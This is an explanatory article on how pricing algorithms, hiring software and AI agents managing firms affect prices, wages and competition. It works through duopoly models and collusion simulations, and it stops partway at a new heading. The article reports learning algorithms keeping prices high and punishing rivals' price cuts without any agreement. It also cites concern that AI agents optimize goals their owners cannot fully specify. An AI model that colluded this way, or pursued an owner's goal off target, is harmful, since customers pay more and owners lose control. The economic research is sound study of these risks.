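# AI agents as company managers: what economics predicts for prices, jobs and competition

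## Which company decisions software now makes, and how economists judge the result

Companies use software for many decisions that managers used to make, such as what to charge for a hotel room, which applicants to interview and who works on Saturday. Most of this software does a narrow task. A pricing algorithm, which sets or recommends a firm's prices from data, typically takes in past sales, stock levels and rivals' prices. It forecasts how many customers each possible price would bring and picks the one that best serves a target such as revenue or profit. The OECD briefing *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes pricing algorithms in roughly this way. Some companies are now also trying AI agents, systems (usually running on a language model) that receive a goal and work out the steps towards it themselves. Economists disagree about whether this use of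 software benefits customers, workers or even owners, and the answer depends partly on how much of the decision a firm hands over.

### Recommendations, automatic decisions and open goals

In the mildest form of automation, software recommends a decision and a person can override it. At some hotels, an algorithm suggests a room rate, and a pricing manager accepts it or enters another. In hiring, software ranks applications so that a recruiter can start at the top. The recruiter still decides, at least formally, though nobody may ever open applications far down the list.

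A firm goes further when it lets the software act and keeps only the power to step in. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) point to a large e-commerce company whose algorithms set prices by default, while staff intervene only to overwrite them. Shift-scheduling software can work the same way, filling next week's rota by itself within limits the employer has set, such as maximum hours.

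An AI agent given only a goal isn't told which decisions it will face. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, borrow an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to choose the products, suppliers and prices. The clearest cases in pricing so far come from the laboratory. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told language models in everyday words to maximise a firm's long-term profit and let them choose the method. Fish and colleagues also note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but an airline can buy such a tool and still limit what it decides. For decisions about staff, the closest examples are the few experimental shops that AI agents run.

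How much control people keep over pricing software affects whether they use it and what then happens to prices. Normann and colleagues put 300 participants in the role of competing firms. One group set prices by hand, a second could take an algorithm's advice and override it, and a third could hand over pricing to the algorithm, but only for a whole game at a time. The algorithm had learned by trial and error to maintain the monopoly price when competing against a copy of itself, and participants knew that it could raise their profits. Between 45% and 86% chose to use it, depending on the group and the game, and more did so when they could override it. By the last of five games, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it, because participants kept overriding the advice or undercutting the algorithm. An algorithm that keeps prices high against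 a copy of itself may therefore fail to do so in a market where people can still intervene.

### How common the software is

The best recent figures on algorithmic pricing come from a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 British firms, carried out between November 2025 and January 2026 (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026, *This time it's personal*). Among firms in consumer-facing sectors, 21% used "market-responsive" pricing, in which algorithms, with or without AI, adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors. Firms expected that share to reach 31% within a year. The Bank separately counted simple preset rules, such as peak and off-peak tickets, and personalised prices, which are still mostly loyalty schemes. In British hotels, about 15% of room rates changed at least once a month in 2005, and about 80% do now, but hotel prices have risen roughly in line with those of other services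 over that period.

American firms do not disclose whether they use AI to set prices, so economists at the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, counted job adverts. Between 2010 and 2024, the share of pricing jobs that involved AI rose more than tenfold, while pricing jobs as a share of all jobs fell by more than a third. Firms that were already large in 2010 were much more likely to adopt AI pricing. The adverts are good evidence that AI pricing is spreading, but poor evidence of how common it is. Deloitte, a consultancy, posted the most adverts for AI pricing jobs, and presumably hires many of these people to work on its clients' prices.

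Software for managing staff looks far more common, mainly because the definition is so wide. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The survey covered fifteen uses, from allocating schedules to sanctioning poor work. A firm counts as an adopter even if its only tool records working time, and the tools don't have to involve AI. Weightier uses are much rarer, with 14% of firms across all six countries having tools for sanctioning poor performance. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) gives a figure closer to actual delegation, because it counts workplaces where algorithms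 or AI make decisions that affect employees' working lives.

Estimates of AI use in hiring vary even more depending on who conducts the survey. SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their HR departments used AI, and 27% said their organisations used it in recruiting. The share using AI in HR was 60% among the largest organisations and 33% among small ones. Most uses were routine, such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews.

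Commercial polls give much higher numbers. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 hiring managers by the résumé service Resume Genius, in which 79% said their company used AI somewhere in hiring and 35% said it screened or ranked applications. In another poll, reported in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said AI rejected applicants before any person had looked at them. Such a rejection would be a consequential automatic decision, but the 65% is hard to reconcile with SHRM's figure of 27% for any use of AI in recruiting. The SHRM numbers seem safer to rely on, at least until someone asks about automatic rejection in a survey with a documented sample.

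Counts of AI use in general have the same problem. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the start of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared that figure with 78% from another business survey taken at almost the same time. The 78% figure weights each firm by its employment, so it approximates the share of workers at firms that use AI, and it is higher partly because large firms adopt AI more. Weighting explains only part of the gap, because the Census figure rises only to 32% when Bonney and colleagues weight it the same way. The rest must come from which firms answered and how the question was asked.

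Nobody has counted how many companies give an AI agent a goal and leave the rest to it. Neither the Bank of England's three pricing categories nor the OECD's fifteen uses include this case.

### Two firms and two benchmark prices

To judge a price, economists compare it with what firms would charge under competition and under monopoly. A small example gives both. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, say two brands of coffee. Each unit costs 3 to make, and each firm sells

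q = 12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price).

So a firm that raises its price by 1 loses two units of sales, one of which goes to the rival.

Write p for a firm's own price and r for its rival's. The firm's profit is its margin times its sales, (p − 3)(12 − 2p + r). Profit peaks where a small change in p no longer alters it, which happens when 18 − 4p + r = 0, or

p = 4.5 + r/4.

This rule gives the firm's best response to any price its rival might set. The rival follows the same rule, and both rules are satisfied only when each firm charges 6. Each firm then sells 6 units at a margin of 3 and earns 18. Neither can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, so game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and 6 is the competitive price. The competitive price is not ideal, since it is twice the cost of production. Each brand has customers who prefer it, so firms keep a margin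 even when they compete honestly.

If one owner controls both brands and charges the same price p for each, each brand sells 12 − p and earns a profit of (p − 3)(12 − p). This profit is highest midway between 3 and 12, so the monopoly price is 7.5. At that price, each brand sells 4.5 units at a margin of 4.5 and earns 20.25. The two firms together earn 4.5 more than before. Buyers lose far more, because their surplus, the difference between what the coffee is worth to them and what they pay, falls from 36 to 20.25.

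Any price above 6 is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. A common measure is the collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that firms capture. It is 0 when each firm earns 18 and 1 when each earns 20.25. At a price of 6.75, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, each firm earns about 19.7 and the index is already 0.75.

### Collusion, managers and wages

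At a price of 7.5, each firm has a reason to undercut the other. If its rival stays at 7.5, a firm's most profitable price is 6.375, which earns it about 22.8 for the round and leaves the rival with about 15.2. The high price can last only if something prevents this undercutting.

Collusion can rest on an agreement, which makes it explicit, and it is still explicit if software carries out the agreement. The OECD describes a 2016 case in which the British competition authority found that two sellers of posters on Amazon, Trod and GBE, had agreed not to undercut each other and had used pricing software to keep to the deal.

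In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. If the punishment is a permanent return to a price of 6, a firm that cuts its price gains about 2.5 in profit once and then loses 2.25 in every later round. Whether that deters the firm depends on its discount factor, the weight from 0 to 1 that it puts on next round's profit relative to this round's.

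Many writers on algorithms use "collusion" more loosely. Fish and colleagues follow a definition of algorithmic collusion that covers any supracompetitive outcome learning algorithms produce without human design. Two programs that both charge 7 because neither has properly tried a lower price would count, even though no threat of retaliation keeps the price there. The difference matters for remedies, because a program that has tried too few prices may only need to try more.

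The discussion so far has treated each firm as a single decision-maker seeking profit. In practice, owners hire managers, who may want other things, such as a quiet life or a larger department, and who know more about the business than the owners do. This is the owner-manager problem, which economists call principal-agent. Contracts help, but no contract can cover every situation. Hadfield and Koh argue that designers of AI agents face the same problem, because they cannot specify in advance everything that should count as success. The agents pursue something with great persistence, yet "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

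The last term, monopsony power, is an employer's ability to pay workers less than their output is worth without losing all of them, perhaps because other jobs are far away or hard to compare. The most profitable wage depends on how readily workers leave. An employer that loses 4% of its staff for every 1% it cuts wages earns the most by paying four fifths of what the last worker adds to revenue. If it would lose only 2%, the most profitable share is two thirds.

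### Five predictions

One group of economists expects software to make markets work better by lowering costs, adjusting prices to demand faster and helping buyers compare offers. These effects should keep the coffee price near 6 or lower it. A second prediction is that learning algorithms will raise the price towards 7.5 without any agreement, because they learn that price cuts bring retaliation. A third view is that prices can exceed 6 even without retaliation. An owner who commits to a pricing rule, or gives the manager a goal other than profit, changes how the rival responds, and both firms may end up charging more.

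The fourth prediction is that software which instructs, watches and scores staff will add to employers' monopsony power. The fifth is that AI managers will not reliably pursue the owner's profit, in which case the price could be almost anything, even below the cost of 3. More than one of these predictions could be true, since the same company could charge its customers less and pay its staff less.

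The predictions differ on questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether language models learn to keep prices up outside simple laboratory markets, when products, rivals and time horizons vary. If they don't, the case for expecting collusion is much weaker. Field data can show whether prices rose where firms adopted pricing algorithms, but Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy (2026), in *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, judge the existing research inconclusive. For workers, the questions are whether automated hiring picks better people and what then happens to pay. The predictions also differ on whether firms will need fewer managers and grow larger, which would change how many rivals are left to compete. If prices rise without an agreement to raise them, courts will have to decide whether competition law, which developed around agreements, applies.

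## The view that algorithmic managers make markets work better

Optimists argue that owners hand decisions to software because it has better information than the managers it replaces. As a result, they expect prices to follow costs and demand more closely, competition between sellers' software to keep margins down, and jobs to go to better applicants. These claims rest on different assumptions, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

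### When an owner should give up a decision

Economists usually start from the model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. If a hotel's pricing manager has 300 suggested rates to check before lunch, she will approve nearly all of them, so the software has real authority even though she has the right to reject any rate. In the model, a boss who knows little does best to approve a proposal as long as the proposer's aims are close enough to her own, because a blind choice could turn out much worse.

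Aghion and Tirole modelled human subordinates, who must work to find out which project is good. A boss who rarely overrules a subordinate gives him more reason to do that work, but loses some control. Software doesn't need this incentive, and if the subordinate's effort is fixed, the model implies that an owner never gains by giving up her veto. The case for fully automatic decisions therefore has to rest on other reasons, such as the owner's limited time, the speed at which prices must change, or the damage people do when they override good advice. Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the subordinate acts without approval and the boss, because intervening has drawbacks, steps in afterwards only when a lot is at stake. The e-commerce company whose staff can overwrite its algorithms' prices works roughly this way.

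Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to an owner who has both a human manager and an AI. The AI works toward the owner's aims but sometimes finds no answer. The manager can also find answers, but he has his own preferences.

Suppose a shop must pick one product line for the season. The best line for the owner earns her 100. The manager prefers another line, perhaps because it is easier to sell, and that one earns her 80. The AI identifies the owner's best line half the time and otherwise finds nothing. The manager's chance of learning which line is which equals his effort, a number from 0 to 1. Some lines would lose so much money that nobody picks one without knowing which it is.

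If the manager's effort is 0.5 and the AI has the final say, the owner expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 70. If the manager has the final say and works just as hard, the owner expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 65. She expects 5 less because, when the manager and the AI have both found an answer, the manager chooses his favourite.

But the manager works harder when he has the final say. Suppose his favourite line is worth 1 to him, the owner's best line is worth 0.2, and an effort of e costs him e²/2. When the AI has the final say, his work matters only in the half of cases where the AI finds nothing, so he chooses an effort of 0.5. When he has the final say, failing to find his favourite still leaves him with an expected 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so he chooses an effort of 0.9. The owner then expects 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 77, more than the 70 she gets when the AI decides. If the AI finds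 the answer 80% of the time, she does better letting it decide, with about 83 rather than 80. The two arrangements are equally good for her at a success rate of about 73%.

Without AI, the manager in this example would put in full effort and the owner would earn 80, more than she earns with the half-reliable AI in either arrangement. An AI with the final say would have to succeed three quarters of the time to match that. The numbers are exaggerated, because real managers don't become perfectly informed when left alone, but Athey and colleagues find the same effect more generally. An owner may even prefer a biased AI, if the manager dislikes its choices enough to work harder to avoid them.

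The argument for letting the AI decide also depends heavily on the AI sharing the owner's aims. At a success rate of 80%, its advantage over the manager disappears if its choices are worth 95 to the owner instead of 100. A gap that size is easy to imagine, given the incomplete goals that Hadfield and Koh describe.

### Prices that follow demand and cost

A firm presumably adjusts its prices more often because doing so raises its profit. Optimists claim that it also raises total surplus, the combined gains of buyers and sellers. This can happen, for example, in a town with 100 hotel rooms, where each occupied room costs its owner 20 a night. Half of the nights are quiet, when 120 − p guests want a room at price p, and half are busy, when 220 − p do.

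At a fixed rate of 70, half the rooms are empty on quiet nights, although many people would pay more than the 20 it costs to host them. On busy nights, 150 people want the 100 rooms, which go to whoever books first, including some who care little about the trip. If the hotels compete and can change their rates, the price falls to 20 on quiet nights and rises to 120 on busy ones. Every room is then full, and on busy nights the rooms go to the guests who value them most. The table adds up one quiet night and one busy night, and assumes that luck decides who books first under the fixed rate.

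| | Fixed rate of 70 | Flexible rates, competing hotels | Flexible rates, one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-night guests | 1,250 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Busy-night guests | 7,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hotels | 7,500 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Total surplus | 16,250 | 20,000 | 18,750 |

With competing hotels, guests as a group gain 1,250 and hotels gain 2,500, though people who can travel only on busy nights lose. If one owner has all the rooms, the total gain to guests and the owner is still positive, but guests lose 2,500. The owner raises the busy-night rate to 120 and keeps the quiet-night rate at 70, which is already its most profitable price. So flexible prices are still efficient without competition, but they may not help customers.

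The effect of flexible rates also depends on the starting price. A single owner who had to charge the same rate every night would choose 120 and leave the hotel empty on quiet nights. Flexible rates would then bring in guests on quiet nights without hurting anyone.

Prices that follow costs bring a similar but smaller gain. In the coffee market described earlier, suppose the unit cost alternates between 1.5 and 4.5 instead of staying at 3. If both firms keep charging the old competitive price of 6, total surplus averages 72 per round. If both adjust, the competitive price alternates between 5 and 7, people buy more coffee when it is cheap to make, and total surplus averages 74. Buyers and firms each get half of the gain. The buyers' half would disappear if the software also weakened competition just enough to raise the average price by about 0.08, or 1.4%.

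Buyers can use software too. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI shopping agents may search more easily and have more information about what is on offer, both of which would increase competition. In the coffee market, suppose better comparison makes each firm lose three units when it raises its price by 1, with two of them going to the rival. The competitive price then falls from 6 to 5.25, while the monopoly price stays at 7.5. This requires the agents to look for what their users want. Hadfield and Koh warn that the agents could favour particular marketplaces, or that outsiders could manipulate their choices.

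### Why many learning methods reach the competitive price

In these examples, the firms start at the competitive price. Pricing software usually has to find that price, often without information about rivals' costs or how customers will respond. Theorists judge such software by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned with different prices, given what its rivals actually charged. External regret compares its earnings with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Swap regret compares them with what it would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative, such as charging 7 every time it charged 8. A learning method has no regret, in either sense, if its regret per round shrinks to zero over time.

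The gap between the two standards is large. Suppose two sellers offer an identical good that costs nothing to make. In each round one buyer, who will pay up to 8, buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. Over eight rounds both charge 1 four times, 2 twice, 4 once and 8 once, so each earns 10. A seller who had instead charged just under 1 in every round would have won all eight sales and earned about 8. Charging just under 2 would have won four sales and also earned about 8, as would charging just under 4 for two sales or just under 8 for one. No fixed price would have earned more than 10, so neither seller has any external regret, even though the price averages 2.5 above cost.

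Both sellers do have swap regret. In the round at 8, a seller who charged 7.99 would have taken the whole sale and earned about 4 more. Once the sellers correct this, their highest price is just under 8. Undercutting that price is also profitable, so the correction repeats until almost no margin is left.

In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that two sellers of identical goods with equal costs and no swap regret end up earning at most what they would by pricing one step, such as a cent, above cost. This holds for any demand curve where higher prices never attract more buyers. Under the weaker standard of no external regret, some pairs of learning methods can keep prices high indefinitely. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, and a given method that meets the weaker standard may still end up competing.

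One seller with no swap regret is not always enough to bring prices down. Maiti and colleagues constructed a case in which such a seller and a rival that meets only the weaker standard both earn high profits. With three or more sellers, two with no swap regret are enough. More sellers also help under the weaker standard. In Maiti and colleagues' calculations, the highest profits it allows became negligible beyond five firms.

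Undercutting is unusually attractive when goods are identical, because a tiny price cut wins every customer. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) also studied goods that differ. They focused on "mean-based" methods, which rarely choose a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's. One version of Exp3, a popular method that gradually shifts towards prices that have earned high profits, is mean-based.

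The coffee market shows why such methods lead to competitive prices. If the rival's price can be anything from 3 to 12, the best response, 4.5 plus a quarter of the rival's price, lies between 5.25 and 7.5. Any price outside that range earns less than the nearer end of the range, whatever the rival does, so a mean-based seller eventually stops using it. Once both sellers have done this, the best responses lie between about 5.81 and 6.38, then between 5.95 and 6.09, and the range keeps narrowing toward the competitive price of 6. Bichler and his co-authors proved that mean-based methods end at or near the competitive price with identical goods and in two standard models of goods that differ. For one market similar to the coffee example, they also calculated that even the weaker regret standard allows only prices near the competitive one.

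*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test. It paired seven learning methods, none of them a language model, with each other and with copies of themselves. Each pair sold identical goods for 10 million rounds, with ten repetitions. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices.

The clearest exception was UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which scores each price by its average past profit plus a bonus if it has rarely tried that price. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the most that buyers would pay. The 2024 paper by Bichler and colleagues cites experiments suggesting that this happens because the two copies come to try the same prices at the same time. Each copy then gets data on what a high price earns when the rival also charges it, but little on what undercutting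 would earn. In the 2024 experiments, high prices mostly disappeared when UCB competed against a different method, and were much less of a problem with more than three sellers.

The other two pairings in the round robin that failed to reach competitive prices both involved PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its pricing policy to raise total profit over time. Prices stayed 25% of the way up when PPO was paired with UCB, and 46% of the way up when it was paired with a method that forecasts the rival's price from recent rounds and picks the best response. PPO still reached competitive prices in five of its seven pairings, so giving software a long-run profit goal does not by itself keep prices high.

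The time that learning takes is a bigger problem for the optimists. Pairs of methods that learned only from their own results (reinforcement learning) took a median of 640,000 rounds to settle. On Amazon, where the average product's price reportedly changed every ten minutes in 2018, that would take about twelve years, during which costs, demand and rivals would have to stay the same. Most of the faster methods in the 2024 experiments reached competitive prices much sooner, but the proof doesn't cover them. It does cover known versions of Exp3, but its authors call those impractically slow.

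Software that sees the rival's price and knows how customers respond can work out what every other price would have earned. Two such methods settled within 10,000 rounds, about ten weeks at Amazon's pace. The optimists' result is therefore most relevant where sellers can see each other's prices, but that is also where firms can most easily spot and punish a price cut. Most of the methods in the round robin choose a price from accumulated results and cannot make a high price depend on the rival's last move, whereas Q-learning can when it remembers past prices.

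### Rules against discretion in hiring

An owner who uses software to score job applicants can always hire the highest scorer or let a manager overrule the software. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a hiring manager may notice things about an applicant that a CV leaves out, but may also discriminate by race or gender. Letting the manager overrule the software produces better hires only if his private knowledge improves the decisions more than his bias and mistakes worsen them.

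Suppose that for each job the top-scoring applicant would produce 100, and the runner-up 96 on average. In one job out of five the runner-up would actually produce 110, and in the other four only 92.5. The software cannot tell these cases apart, but an interview might. A manager who can always tell them apart will overrule the score in one job out of five and raise average output from 100 to 102. Each mistaken override lowers output in that job by 7.5. If he also overrules the score in a third of the remaining jobs, because he misjudges people or prefers those who resemble him, average output falls back to 100.

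With these numbers, overrides are worthwhile only if more than 43% of them are right. The threshold is lower when the scores are closer. If the two applicants have equal scores and the interview is just as informative, 20% is enough, which a manager would reach by overruling at random. If the runner-up is 12 points behind, the manager needs to be right almost 90% of the time. This is an argument for letting managers choose freely among applicants with similar scores and having them follow the software otherwise.

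The comparison assumes that the score predicts how well people will do the job. Software that learned from managers' past decisions may instead predict whom those managers would have hired, and a strict rule would then apply their bias to every applicant. Training on job performance records is better, but employers have them only for people they hired, so the software may misjudge the kinds of applicants they used to reject.

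The manager must also work to acquire his private knowledge, as in the shop. If he cannot act on what he learns in an interview, he has little reason to conduct it carefully. An employer that imposes the rule first and tests its managers' judgement later may find it poor partly because the rule gave them less reason to learn about candidates. Field studies can measure the quality of managers' overrides, but the results will depend on how much discretion the managers had at the time.

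## The view that learning algorithms will collude without agreeing

Economists who expect collusion study software that can make its price depend on the rival's last move, which most of the learning methods described so far cannot do. They argue that this software can learn tacit collusion just by trying prices and recording profits. Economists generally accept that tacit collusion can last. The evidence that software learns it comes mostly from simulations, and economists disagree about how to interpret them.

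### When a high price can last

In the coffee market, a firm that undercuts a price of 7.5 earns 22.78 instead of 20.25 for one round, then 18 in every later round if its rival responds by charging 6 for ever. A profit of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. So the cut does not pay if

20.25/(1 − δ) ≥ 22.78 + 18δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least about 0.53.

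The threat is believable because 6 is the competitive price, so neither firm gains by departing from it. Lower collusive prices are easier to sustain. At 6.75, the best price cut raises a firm's profit only from 19.69 to 20.32, so a discount factor of 0.27 is enough to prevent it. The firms still capture three quarters of the gain from monopoly.

Impatience is rarely an obstacle to collusion where prices change often. A firm that values next year's profit 5% less than this year's, and sets prices daily, has a discount factor above 0.999 per round. Collusion depends more on firms seeing each other's prices quickly and not knowing which round will be the last. If they knew, neither could punish a price cut in that round, so both would charge 6. A price cut in the round before would then go unpunished too, because both firms would charge 6 in the last round anyway, and the same reasoning applies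 to every earlier round.

Retaliation can support many other prices too. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a standard version in 1986. According to the theorem, any feasible pair of average profits can last in equilibrium if both players are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest profit its rival could force on it. In the coffee market, a firm whose rival charges 3, the cost of production, can still earn about 10.1 by charging 5.25. If neither firm ever sells below cost, both could therefore keep charging 7.5, 6, or even 5, where each earns 14, less than it would by competing normally.

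The theorem identifies which outcomes can last, but it doesn't predict which of them firms will reach or explain how two firms that never talk would come to expect the same one. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes pricing algorithms as one way of selecting among these outcomes, so the details of how the algorithms learn are important.

### How Q-learning sets a price

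Researchers have mostly studied Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of profit estimates. Each row stands for a situation, usually the two prices from the previous round, and each column for a price the firm could charge now. Each cell contains the firm's estimated total discounted profit if it charges that price in that situation and the best price it knows in every later round.

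In each round, the software finds the row for last round's prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a price at random to gather information. It then observes its profit and the rival's price, and updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the next row).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new result moves the estimate.

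Suppose both coffee firms charged 7.5 in the last round, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. In this row, the software has an estimate of 388 for charging 7.5 again and 390 for cutting to 6.375, so it cuts. The rival stays at 7.5 and the software earns 22.78. The next row is the one for prices of 6.375 and 7.5. Earlier cuts like this one led to low prices, so the highest estimate in that row is only 370. The new estimate for the cut is

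0.85 × 390 + 0.15 × (22.78 + 0.95 × 370) = 387.6.

This is below 388, so the next time both firms have charged 7.5, the software will keep charging 7.5. The price cut earned the highest possible profit for that round but still became less attractive, because lower profits usually follow it. Nobody had to program the software to avoid retaliation or give it information about demand or costs.

Q-learning is slow because it updates one cell at a time. It also has no general guarantee of success against another learner, because the proofs that it finds the best policy assume a stable environment, and the rival's behaviour keeps changing as it learns.

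### Two Q-learners in a simulated market

The best-known evidence is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). They had two Q-learning programs sell similar products, each costing 1 to make, to simulated buyers who could also buy nothing. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each program could choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remembered only the two prices set in the previous round, so its table of estimated values had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95.

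The programs chose every price at random at first, then did so less and less often. In the main experiment, the chance that a program would choose at random was 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. A session ended once both programs' preferred prices in every row had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted between 400,000 and several million rounds, depending on how long the programs kept choosing at random.

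Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average collusion index at the end of the sessions ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, and was 0.85 in the main experiment. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopoly's. About a quarter of the sessions in the main experiment ended with both programs charging the same constant price. In the others, the two prices differed or moved in cycles.

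High prices might mean that the programs had not learned to compete, so the researchers checked what happened when collusion could not work. Programs without memory cannot retaliate, and they ended up close to the competitive outcome. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent for less patient programs, and the index fell from above 0.8 to 0.16 as the researchers cut the discount factor to 0.35. The coarse list of prices alone could account for about 0.12 of the remaining 0.16. But the index rose a little when the discount factor fell further. The researchers think this happened because the discount factor also affects how fast the programs learn.

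They then tested directly for punishment. Once the programs had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned policies. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in response, whatever the size of the forced cut. The program that had cut first also charged a low price in the next round, as if it expected the response. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The program that cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit, and cuts like this were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

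After Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price slightly, both prices fell further before they recovered. They argue that this pattern makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if the programs were drifting back to their earlier prices. In about half of the sessions, each program's policy was also a best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged.

Changes to the market weakened the result without removing it. The index was 0.64 with three firms, 0.56 with four, and 0.76 with two firms when one had half the other's costs. It stayed above 0.77 with identical products, although many of the methods in the previous section end up with almost no margin in such markets. The result weakened most when a firm entered and left the market at random. The index then fell below 0.6, punishments were mild, and price cuts were often profitable.

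In these simulations both firms set prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had them take turns, so that each responds to a price its rival has already fixed. Q-learning programs could reach collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly settled into cycles, in which prices move unevenly but stay above the competitive level. Taking turns may make coordination easier because a firm that raises its price is committed to it long enough for the other to follow, which isn't the case when software can reprice at any moment.

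### High prices from a failure to learn

A Q-learner can also stay at a high price because it has stopped trying others. As random trials become rarer, it revisits only a few rows near the usual prices. If a price cut did badly early on, when the rival was choosing prices at random, later trials may never correct the low estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied programs that operate batteries in an electricity market. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and the study showed that poor exploration could explain this. Xu and Zhao (2024) prove that in a class of games that includes price competition, only the one-round equilibrium is stable when players occasionally choose at random. They conclude that apparent collusion comes from too little learning.

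The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also cites experiments in which Q-learners that explored enough did not keep prices high. This result doesn't show whether high prices come from punishment or from poor learning, because heavy exploration should remove them in either case. A firm has little reason to avoid provoking a rival that often picks its price at random anyway, and *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) proves that with enough random exploration no collusive equilibrium exists.

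Exploration that fades slowly is more informative because it gives programs time to test price cuts, yet each rival's behaviour still becomes predictable in the end. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, slower fading made best responses more common and tended to raise the collusion index, although very slow fading eventually lowered it. If poor exploration fully explained the high prices, more exploration should have lowered them.

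In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that some high prices result from a failure to learn. They call these cases spurious and note that they arise even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. One example is a program that makes no random trials, but starts with very high profit estimates for every price and tries each until the results fall short. Their 2020 paper had reported almost perfect collusion from programs set up this way. They still consider that paper's main result genuine, because the programs punished price cuts and their prices depended on the discount factor.

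Other critics focus on the fact that a Q-learner updates only the price it has charged. Suppose the coffee firms can choose only 6 or 7.5. Each firm's profit is then:

| | Rival charges 6 | Rival charges 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 6 | 18 | 22.5 |
| Firm charges 7.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |

Charging 6 earns more in the current round whatever the rival does. A program with information on demand and the rival's price could calculate this every time it charged 7.5, and would soon stop charging that price. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes simulated programs that use such comparisons. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that the comparisons drove prices down to the competitive level among programs that maximized only current profit. Den Boer and colleagues see this as evidence that slightly smarter software would compete.

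This is convincing for short-sighted programs, which have no reason to collude anyway. For patient programs, the comparison leaves out the most important part, which is how the rival would respond. The table shows only what a price of 6 would have earned in one round, not what the rival would have done in the next. A patient program that judged untried prices only by the table would ignore retaliation even if its rival was certain to retaliate.

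Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza explain how prices can be high without punishment or memory. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the model, the programs' estimates become linked because each program's results depend on what both do. In the two-price coffee market, suppose both programs charge 7.5 until one happens to try 6 and earns 22.5. The other now earns 13.5, so its estimate for 7.5 drops and it moves to 6 as well. Both then earn 18, and their estimates for 6 fall towards that figure. If both still have an estimate above 18 for charging 7.5, they go back to it at about the same time, without either having punished the other.

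This linking probably matters most for simple programs. Something similar happened with the paired UCB methods described earlier, which came to try the same prices together. Linking alone cannot explain the result of Calvano and colleagues, whose Q-learners stayed near the competitive price when they had no memory. Banchio and Mantegazza expected memory to make collusion considerably worse, because it lets programs reward and punish.

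### Whether the programs really punish price cuts

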